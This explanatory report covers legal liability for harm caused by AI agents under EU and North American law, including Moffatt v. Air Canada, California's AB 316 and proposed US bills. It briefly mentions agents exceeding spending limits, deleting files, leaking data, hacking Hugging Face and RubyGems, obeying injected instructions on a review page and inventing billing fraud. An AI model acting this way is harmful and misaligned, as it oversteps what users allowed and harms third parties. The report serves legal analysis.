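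### Which agents are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the act's Annex III, which, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes, includes uses in recruitment, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the email agent and the shoe-buying agent probably would not.

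General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs. On this reading, many general assistants would need logs. But the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

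The law firm Arthur Cox notes that having a person approve the agent's decisions does not change its classification. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, but the provider must document its reasons, register the system and show its assessment to the authorities if they ask. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, for example by using a general email agent to screen applicants.

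None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Whether such agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

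The same regulation narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that only improve performance or convenience. Matthias's learning lift would probably not need a log under this rule unless its failures endangered someone.

### Software as a product

An injured person can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act's logging duties. The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

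Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory notes that explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. The maker of Matthias's lift therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift had changed its own parameters.

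The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old directive covers earlier products. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, and was corrected in May 2026. An older agent can also come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, for example by giving it a new purpose that makes it more dangerous and that its maker's risk assessment did not foresee.

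Each member state had to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had draft laws, and some of them expected to adopt these in the autumn. Seven others had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had said it would meet the deadline.

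Late adoption matters because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the consumer may have a claim against the state. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

### A claim for deleted photographs

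Suppose a consumer in Lithuania buys a newly released agent in March 2027 and asks it to sort her family photographs by year. It deletes all 4,000, and she has no other copy. A data recovery firm charges her €900 and retrieves most of them.

The directive covers the destruction of data and the cost of restoring them, so it covers her loss. If she could have downloaded the pictures again for free, she might have no financial loss to claim. She also could not claim for any pictures she used for work, even if she used them privately as well. The rule for physical property is more generous, and excludes only things used exclusively for work.

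The claimant can sue the agent's maker. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If the maker built another company's defective model into the agent, both companies may be liable, and she can claim the whole sum from either.

Once she has sued and shown enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the log of her session, the maker's tests of the delete function and other customers' complaints. To show that her claim is plausible, she has her written instruction, her computer's record of when the files disappeared, and the recovery firm's report. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

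The maker cannot satisfy such an order by sending her millions of raw log entries. It may have to compile documents specially, and the court can require it to present complicated material in a form she can understand. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, Germany's draft law also covers data from monitoring products in use, but allows disclosure only in a pending case. A consumer there may therefore have to risk the cost of suing before she learns what the log contains.

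**Filling the gaps.** Article 10 allows the court to presume a defect in several situations, and the maker can try to rebut each presumption.

| When the court presumes a defect | Does it help the owner of the photographs? |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Yes, if the maker has the log and withholds it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Probably not, because no logging duty is likely to cover this agent |
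| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Yes, if she can show that the agent deleted the files |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect is likely | Yes, if the malfunction is not obvious enough |

If the maker cannot produce usable records because it deletes all session logs after 30 days, it is unclear whether this counts as failing to disclose. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the maker can argue that it has disclosed everything it has. A court would probably be less sympathetic if the maker had deleted the log after receiving her complaint. But the directive does not harmonise the penalties for disobeying a disclosure order, so the answer may depend on national law.

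So she would do better to rely on the obvious malfunction. The EU's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and an agent that deletes photographs when told to sort them comes close. The maker might reply that she had asked for duplicates to be removed and that the agent misjudged which ones to keep. In that case she can argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this argument even easier, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

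She also has to show that the defect caused the loss. The court presumes this if the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes, and lost files are a typical result of a faulty delete function.

The maker is now worse off without the log. If she did approve the deletion on a screen that clearly described it, the maker could have used a record of her approval to argue that the agent was not defective, or that her own carelessness should reduce the award. Without that record, the maker has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests showing that the agent always asks before deleting.

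The maker's other defences are weak. Its terms of service cannot exclude liability to her. If a stranger had hidden in one of the image files an instruction to delete everything, that would not reduce the maker's liability, provided the agent was defective for obeying it. Accidental deletion is a familiar danger, so the maker would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, and Finland does not allow this defence at all.

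She should therefore recover the €900. National rules on non-financial loss determine whether she also receives compensation for the permanently lost pictures.

### The same agent overspends

Now suppose she gives the agent a €200 limit to buy online storage and it spends €1,100. The maker has a complete, signed log that shows her limit and the purchase, so nobody disputes what went wrong. She has again lost €900, but the directive probably gives her no remedy.

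The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data. It also covers financial losses that result from one of these, such as the recovery firm's bill. According to the recitals, a financial loss without such damage (pure economic loss) does not by itself make a manufacturer liable. The rules on disclosure and presumptions do not help her either, because they apply only to claims under the directive.

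She may still have a claim for breach of contract or under national negligence law, or her card company may have promised to refund agents' mistakes. She would have to meet whatever standard of proof the national law or the promise sets. The dispute over a $240 pair of shoes would end the same way, since breaching a signed spending limit still causes only a financial loss.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

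Privacy breaches are also excluded, so the person whose details leaked in the email case would have to rely on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation. Similarly, an applicant whom a hiring agent rejects because of her sex would need discrimination law. Yet the AI Act requires the hiring agent to keep a log and does not require one from the agent that deleted the photographs. The AI Act and the directive therefore overlap less than their subjects suggest, because the systems that must keep logs often cause harm the directive does not cover.

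Only natural persons can claim under the directive for their own losses. Others may sue on their behalf or take over their claims, as an insurer might after paying out. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, however good the evidence, because it is a company. The company that sent an invoice for $960 instead of $1,200 could not have used it either.

Deployers are often outside the directive too. A travel company that uses another firm's agent to serve its customers is not normally the agent's manufacturer. It becomes one if it sells the agent under its own name, modifies it substantially before putting it into use, or develops it for its own use. Otherwise, a customer harmed by the agent would have to sue the developer under the directive, or the travel company under national law.

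An agent outside the high-risk list is still a product, so its maker can be liable even though the AI Act doesn't require a log. But the claimant loses one of the presumptions. A court should presume that a product is defective if the law requires the product to log its operation and it has no means of doing so. Owners of ordinary consumer agents will rarely be able to use this presumption.

Claims are harder to prove when several firms each hold part of the record. In a hypothetical case from an opinion piece in the Observer, one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a third dispenses the drug and a drone delivers it, but the patient receives the wrong medication. Each firm has at best a log of its own system, and nobody has recorded what one agent passed to the next.

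The directive solves part of this problem. If two manufacturers are liable for the same injury, the patient can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. But she still has to prove that one of the products was defective, perhaps with the help of a presumption. Article 9 gives her access only to evidence held by the firms she sues, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the prescribing firm pays her and then seeks repayment from the diagnostic firm, it has to make its case without a record of the handover. A small software supplier may also have a contract that protects it from such a claim.

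### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to accompany the product rules and address some of these cases. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a passage from that year's product liability proposal, which says the directive would set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. The directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any loss that national law compensates.

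The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of that year and links it to wider worry in the EU about over-regulation, following the United States' turn towards deregulation.

Supporters of the withdrawal argued that companies already had to prepare for the AI Act and the new product rules, and that the EU should see how those worked before adding a third law. Critics answered that victims would face different national rules on fault, most written long before AI agents existed. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, said its withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies.

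The critics are right about the gap, but the proposal would have filled less of it than its name suggests. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so they would not have helped the consumer whose agent overspent. The proposal also would not have changed ordinary German negligence law, which does not usually compensate pure economic loss. The rejected job applicant lost more from the withdrawal, because under the proposal a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the hiring agent.

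### Does the law reward good records?

A company might respond to the directive by keeping careful logs that can clear it, as the EU intended, or by keeping as few records as possible so that it has nothing to disclose. The recitals describe the presumption against a defendant that fails to disclose as an incentive to comply, but this may encourage companies to disclose the records they have without encouraging them to create more.

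The maker's choice can be expressed as a simple comparison. Let D be the value of a claim, q the probability that complete records would show a defect, r the probability that a court would find against a maker without records, and c the cost of logging per claim. Keeping records is cheaper if

q × D + c < r × D

If each claim is for €900, a defect is behind 30% of claims and logging costs €50 per claim, a maker with records expects to pay 0.3 × 900 + 50 = €320 per claim. A maker without records expects to pay €540 if courts find against such makers 60% of the time, but only €180 if they do so 20% of the time, in which case it saves money by not keeping records. The figures are invented, and logs also help a company fix faults, but the example shows how much the financial incentive to keep logs depends on r, the rate at which courts find against makers without records. Courts will largely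 determine r by how readily they accept that a malfunction was obvious or that proof was excessively difficult.

There is no direct evidence yet of what companies will do, because the new rules cover only products launched since 9 December 2026. Lawyers' advice to clients is indirect evidence. Matheson tells businesses to keep retrievable evidence about safety, performance and decisions. Reed Smith also recommends preparing for disclosure, and warns that in many member states the duty to disclose can extend to communications with a company's own lawyers. That warning could lead staff to write less down. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* predicts that the presumptions will ease the claimant's burden of proof considerably in practice, which would raise r and favour keeping records.

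The Observer's contributor is more pessimistic about records shared between firms. When a chain of agents fails, each firm wants to blame the next, and a log that traces the handover might show that the firm itself was at fault. This argument rests on incentives rather than evidence of what firms have done, but it fits the comparison above, since a firm that expects another in the chain to pay has a low r and little reason to log more.

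The effect probably depends on the kind of record. A log of tool calls and approvals can help the maker's defence as well as the claimant's case, and the maker can rarely rebut a presumption without one. An internal memo warning that the agent sometimes deletes files is much less useful to the defence. It would help a claimant prove the defect and make it hard for the maker to argue that nobody could have discovered it. Companies may therefore log what their agents do but avoid writing about why the agents fail, even though that information would help most to prevent further accidents.

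A company that routinely deletes logs may also have none left when a consumer sues. The consumer has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, and it doesn't apply to most consumer agents. Courts could discourage early deletion by presuming a defect more readily when a company could cheaply have kept the log, though data protection law may sometimes justify the deletion.

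Better evidence should come from court cases. Member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments in cases brought under the directive, and the Commission has to collect them in a public database and evaluate the law by 9 December 2030. The database will not include claims that companies settle or that consumers abandon because they could not find out what the agent had done.

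## North American law: who answers for an agent's act

The new European rules have produced no judgments on agents yet, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, which had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought flights there and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow retroactive claims.

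In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

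Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Rivers did not need information about how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada supplied none. He held the airline's missing evidence against it. Air Canada relied on a contract that it did not produce, and it offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

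Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights, which should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees raised the C$650.88 difference to a total of C$812.02.

The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the provincial court, but it does not bind other courts. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to a small claims court. A higher court can also review the tribunal's decisions, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates with a different airline dispute. The law firm Dickinson Wright nevertheless expects US courts to reach the same result as Rivers, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

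That is likely in cases with similar facts, but this case was easy because the chatbot gave the information on the company's own website and the customer kept a copy. Rivers did not have to consider an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, or one whose parts come from several companies.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The state Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among the opponents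 of an earlier version.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to sue, so claimants must still sue under some other law. Defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also argue that someone else was partly at fault.

In the email case, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to disclose the customer's data. It could still argue that the customer's loss came from a different leak, that nobody could have expected the agent to send such a message, or that the supplier of the faulty skill was mostly to blame.

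California's AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that its agent acted by itself, but the developer may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The two arguments are close, because the developer's best evidence of unpredictability may be how independently the agent works. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning lift could also argue that the lift's behavior was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore leaves part of the responsibility gap open, although this argument weakens each time a similar accident becomes public.

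### Negligence, product liability and agency

Claimants in the United States mostly have to rely on law that predates AI agents. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with an AI agent |
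|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises | Learning what the company knew and which precautions it skipped |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, it was defective or lacked adequate warnings, and this caused the harm | Persuading the court that software is a product and that a safer design was possible |
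| Agency | The company authorised the act or, if an employee did it, the act was part of the job | In law, a program is neither an agent nor an employee |

A negligence claim over the leaked email would depend on how the company set up its agent. The claimant could argue that a careful company would not have given an agent both customer records and an email account without requiring approval for each message. To prove causation, she would have to show that the missing precaution would probably have stopped this email. Rerunning the task with an approval step could help her show this.

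She also needs an injury that the court recognises, and embarrassment alone may not be enough. US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence or product liability cases, so the consumer whose agent spent €1,100 instead of €200 might have as much trouble in the United States as in Europe. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is one of the exceptions.

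Product liability can be easier to prove because the claimant can focus on the product instead of the company's conduct. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For the agent that deleted a family's photographs, the alternative could be a version that asks before deleting anything.

US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character, and she sued the company that ran it. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as her claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's replies.

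The judge ruled only that the claims could go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. If other courts adopt her distinction, though, it should help people harmed by agents, because deleting a file or moving money is easier to separate from the expression of ideas than a chatbot's conversation is.

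In agency law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for another, called the principal. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The firm concludes that this puts companies at a disadvantage, because they cannot claim that their software acted on its own.

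Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. So if a person's shopping agent orders shoes, that person has probably bought them.

Treating an AI agent as only a tool may help the company when the agent causes an accident. An employer has to answer for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer was careful. If the agent is only a tool, the victim can't use that rule and will often have to prove that the company itself was careless. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, on how much this changes. He testified at a Senate hearing about the Hugging Face break-in that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them "read like a criminal indictment".

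A company that supplies an AI system can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a supplier of hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. This theory could help an applicant rejected by an AI hiring agent hold the supplier liable as well as the employer.

### Hacking that no person intended

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It carries criminal penalties and lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under current law for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

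Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees in part. He thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone's computer can credibly deny knowing that this might happen. His argument is good for showing recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but weaker for showing intent, because a company may know that its agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one is doing so now.

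The same difficulty arises outside hacking. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical hospital that tells an agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After several months the agent starts assigning false billing codes so that the government pays more. A person who did this "knowingly and willfully" could go to prison for up to ten years, but nobody at the hospital knew about the false codes.

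On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the mental state that the hacking law requires. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

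The present act already punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Under the bill, knowingly running the agent would apparently be enough instead. It is less clear whether the user or the agent must be reckless, because recklessness in law normally means consciously taking a risk, which a program does not do. Before the announcement, Hawley described users who deploy agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Applying the test to the user is the more sensible reading, since investigators can find evidence of what a person knew.

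The "had reason to know" test for developers is strict because it is close to a test for ordinary carelessness, which is an unusual basis for sending someone to prison. Participants in the discussion Keith reports warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful. The test would be easier to defend if it applied only to claims for compensation.

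Under the bill, prosecutors in the Hugging Face case could easily show that OpenAI knew its models had some ability to hack, because it was testing that ability. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the best evidence would be OpenAI's alerts and decisions before the attack. The RubyGems case would be harder, because prosecutors would have to establish what OpenAI knew in May, before it had investigated its agents' activity.

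Hawley said the bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said heads of AI companies would face prison if they did not develop the technology responsibly. MeriTalk's summary of the bill lists no fines or prison terms and mentions no duty to keep records. Without such a duty, a developer that kept few records might be harder to convict.

Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while Hawley's press release uses the word "announced". Congress had not passed it by 9 November, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Another proposal, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

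Some claimants have sued without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, he wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. These cases may show how far state law can reach before any federal bill passes.

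### The AI AGENT Act: duties to the user

Senator Mark Warner's bill has a similar name but deals mainly with the relationship between an agent's provider and user. He published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill concerns "custodial user agents", which people choose to act for them on shopping sites, social media and other online services.

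FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists the main duties in the June draft. A provider would have to register with the FTC, act as a prudent person would, and avoid using its access to a customer's financial accounts for its own benefit. It could not sell the user's data or use them for advertising. Its agent would need the user's specific consent to pass authority to another agent, a matter that version 0.2 of AP2 leaves to developers. No contract could waive the provider's duties of loyalty and care.

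According to FindKnowDo, the provider would also have to keep real-time records that the user can inspect. These could have helped the shoe buyer whose agent followed hidden instructions on a review page. If the records included the pages the agent read, the buyer could show that the agent had been misled, whereas a list of purchases alone would add little to the receipts.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
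|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators and developers of AI agents | Providers of agents that act for users online, and large platforms |
| Conduct | Hacking by agents | Disloyal or imprudent use of a person's accounts and data |
| Mental state | Operator: knowingly running the agent, with recklessness about damage. Developer: knowledge, or reason to know, that the agent could hack | A provider can breach its duties by falling short of what a prudent person would do |
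| Consequences | Criminal and civil liability, and suits by attorneys general | Treatment as an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Records | No duty reported | Real-time records open to the user |
| Status | Announced 1 October 2026 | Introduced 21 July 2026 |

Treating a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice would normally put the FTC in charge of enforcement. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's general statute, so a user would need a separate right to sue or some other claim. The bill does not settle when an agent's act legally binds its user. A summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, which would give outsiders some protection. But the bill would not by itself compensate a company that an agent had attacked.

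### Contracts that leave the customer "solely responsible"

While these bills would increase developers' responsibility, some contracts reduce it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a company rented the model behind its email agent on these terms, it would probably have a weak claim against the developer after a leak.

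The contract's terms cannot take away the claim of the person whose data leaked, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and she did not. She can still sue the developer, the company or both, provided she can prove a claim against them. The contract affects how the two firms divide the cost.

Suppose an agent damages an outside firm's server in California, causing a $100,000 financial loss. A jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the deployer 40%. The firm may collect the full amount from either. If the developer pays it all, it would ordinarily recover $40,000 from the deployer.

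An indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone for claims against them, could change that division. If the deployer had given a valid indemnity for such claims, the developer could recover the whole $100,000. The words "solely responsible" might not be clear enough to have this effect. If the deployer had only $10,000 left, the developer would still bear the other $90,000, whatever the contract provided.

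Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would bar developers from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability to deployers or users, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The National Law Review notes that a deployer could also ask to leave a case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer was independently liable. Without the solvency condition, a victim might be left with a bankrupt developer after a deployer that could pay had left the case.

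### Who could have prevented it, and who can pay?

When one company both develops and runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the RubyGems and Hugging Face attacks, it is the obvious party to pay. It chose the training, the tests and the restrictions, and the victims had no chance to negotiate them.

Choosing who bears a loss is harder when a developer sells an agent to thousands of deployers. The developer can change the model and learn from accidents across all its customers. Each deployer knows its own business and decides which records the agent may open and which actions need approval. It makes sense to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, but who that is can depend on how many people use the agent in the same way.

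Suppose a company could prevent leaks by adding an approval step that costs $2,000 a year, while the developer could prevent the same leaks by spending $1 million on the model. If only one company uses the agent for customer email, the approval step is much cheaper. If 10,000 companies do, their approval steps would cost $20 million a year, so the developer should fix the model. A court would rarely know the real costs this precisely.

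A victim usually knows only the deployer, so the law could reasonably let her claim from the deployer first and let the deployer recover the developer's share. She should also be able to claim directly from a developer that was at fault, in case the deployer cannot pay.

An ordinary user is usually a poor choice to bear liability. The woman who asked an agent to sort her photographs could not inspect its delete function, and few individuals could pay for a serious accident. A user who directs an agent to break into a bank is different, because they chose the harm. The developer might still share liability if it ignored an obvious way to stop such attacks, but the user's intent should count heavily in dividing the loss.

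Assigning fault also does little to compensate victims if the party at fault cannot pay. A start-up with $2 million whose agent causes $50 million of damage could pay only 4% of it. Keith reports that panellists discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that act, the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps their total liability.

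Nuclear reactors are easier to insure this way because the government licenses each one and knows where it is, whereas anyone can download a model and build an agent. A registry like the one in Warner's bill could identify the providers of consumer agents, but it would miss someone running an unregistered agent at home. Insurance would work better for large developers and for deployers in risky fields such as banking. Insurers could demand good logs before paying a claim, which would give companies a reason to keep them even where no statute requires them.

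A no-fault fund could pay victims without anyone having to prove carelessness. The US programme for vaccine injuries works roughly like this, and a small tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund for AI agents could charge developers according to how much people use their systems.

Such a fund could have helped RubyGems, which waited four months for someone to identify the operator. But RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had published the packages. If the fund compensated only harm from agents, victims of human hackers would have a reason to blame an agent, and the fund would need evidence of whether an agent was responsible. The fund would also make careful developers share the cost of a careless developer's accidents, unless it could recover the money from whoever was at fault.

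### Blaming the nearest person

The person nearest to an accident may be blamed for it despite having had little power to prevent it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

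One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had ordered it to close. The operators misread the situation and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. They had relied on a light that, like PunkGo's log, could accurately show what a system had reported and still mislead people about what had happened.

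The employee who reviews an agent's messages could easily be in the same position. With a system like Aegis, a busy agent's false alarms alone could bring more than a hundred requests a day. If the reviewer hurries and approves a harmful email, the log will record the reviewer's name, the time and the approval. It probably won't record that a manager gave one person so many messages, or that the developer designed a screen that hid half the text.

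Logging approvals in more detail could therefore make it easier to blame the wrong person. A fairer record would include what the screen displayed, how long the reviewer had, how many other requests were waiting, and whether the reviewer had authority to stop the agent. The company should also keep records of its decisions about staffing and access, since these may explain the mistake better than the reviewer's approval.

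Existing law partly protects the reviewer, because a victim can usually claim from the employer for an employee's mistake at work, and the employer is more likely to be able to pay. That doesn't stop the company from dismissing the reviewer, or a prosecutor from treating the person who started the agent as its operator. Murphy says he wants to hold executives to account, so he and Hawley should make sure "operator" in their bill means whoever controls the agent's access and safeguards, not the employee told to run it.

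## How assigning responsibility differs from making models safer

Safety work on models lowers the probability that a model acts harmfully, while work on responsibility tries to ensure that, for each harmful act, people can establish what happened, judge it, and make whoever is responsible answer for it. A court can make a company pay for a leaked email, but the payment does not by itself make the company's agent less likely to leak another. Nian and colleagues similarly credit alignment training, adversarial testing and runtime defences with making harmful acts rarer, but say this progress does not show an investigator what a particular agent did.

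### Thirty harmful acts a day

Suppose a company's agents take thirty million actions a day, and one action in a million harms someone. That makes thirty harmful acts a day. If the developer makes the model ten times safer, the number falls to three. This spares twenty-seven people a day, which is better than compensating them afterward. But the three who are still harmed are no better off than before, and if the company keeps no records, they still cannot show what the agent did to them.

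The number of harmful acts that nobody answers for is

U = N × p × (1 − a)

where N is the number of actions, p is the probability that an action is harmful, and a is the share of harmful acts for which someone answers. If nobody ever answers, the original model leaves 30 such acts a day and the safer one leaves 3. Keeping the original model but getting answers in 90% of cases also leaves 3. The safer model is still much the better choice, because it harms three people a day instead of thirty. Doing both would leave 0.3 unanswered acts a day, or about two a week.

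A lower rate of harm does not guarantee fewer victims either. If customers trust the safer model with ten times as many actions, it will again harm thirty people a day.

A safer model also makes individual complaints harder to judge. Suppose every victim complains, and three other people a day complain by mistake, perhaps because an employee sent the email they blame on the agent. Then 30 of the 33 daily complaints are justified with the original model, but only 3 of 6 with the safer one. If the company dismissed all six because its agent fails only once in ten million actions, it would be wrong about half of them. It needs evidence about each act to tell which complaints are justified.

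### Tendencies and single events

| | Making models safer | Assigning responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model's tendencies over many runs | One act and its consequences |
| Evidence | Rates of harm in tests and in use | Proof about a single case |
| Time | Mostly before the act | After the act, using records made at the time |
| Who must act | The developer, and deployers that restrict the agent | Whoever keeps the records, then investigators, courts and the party that must answer |

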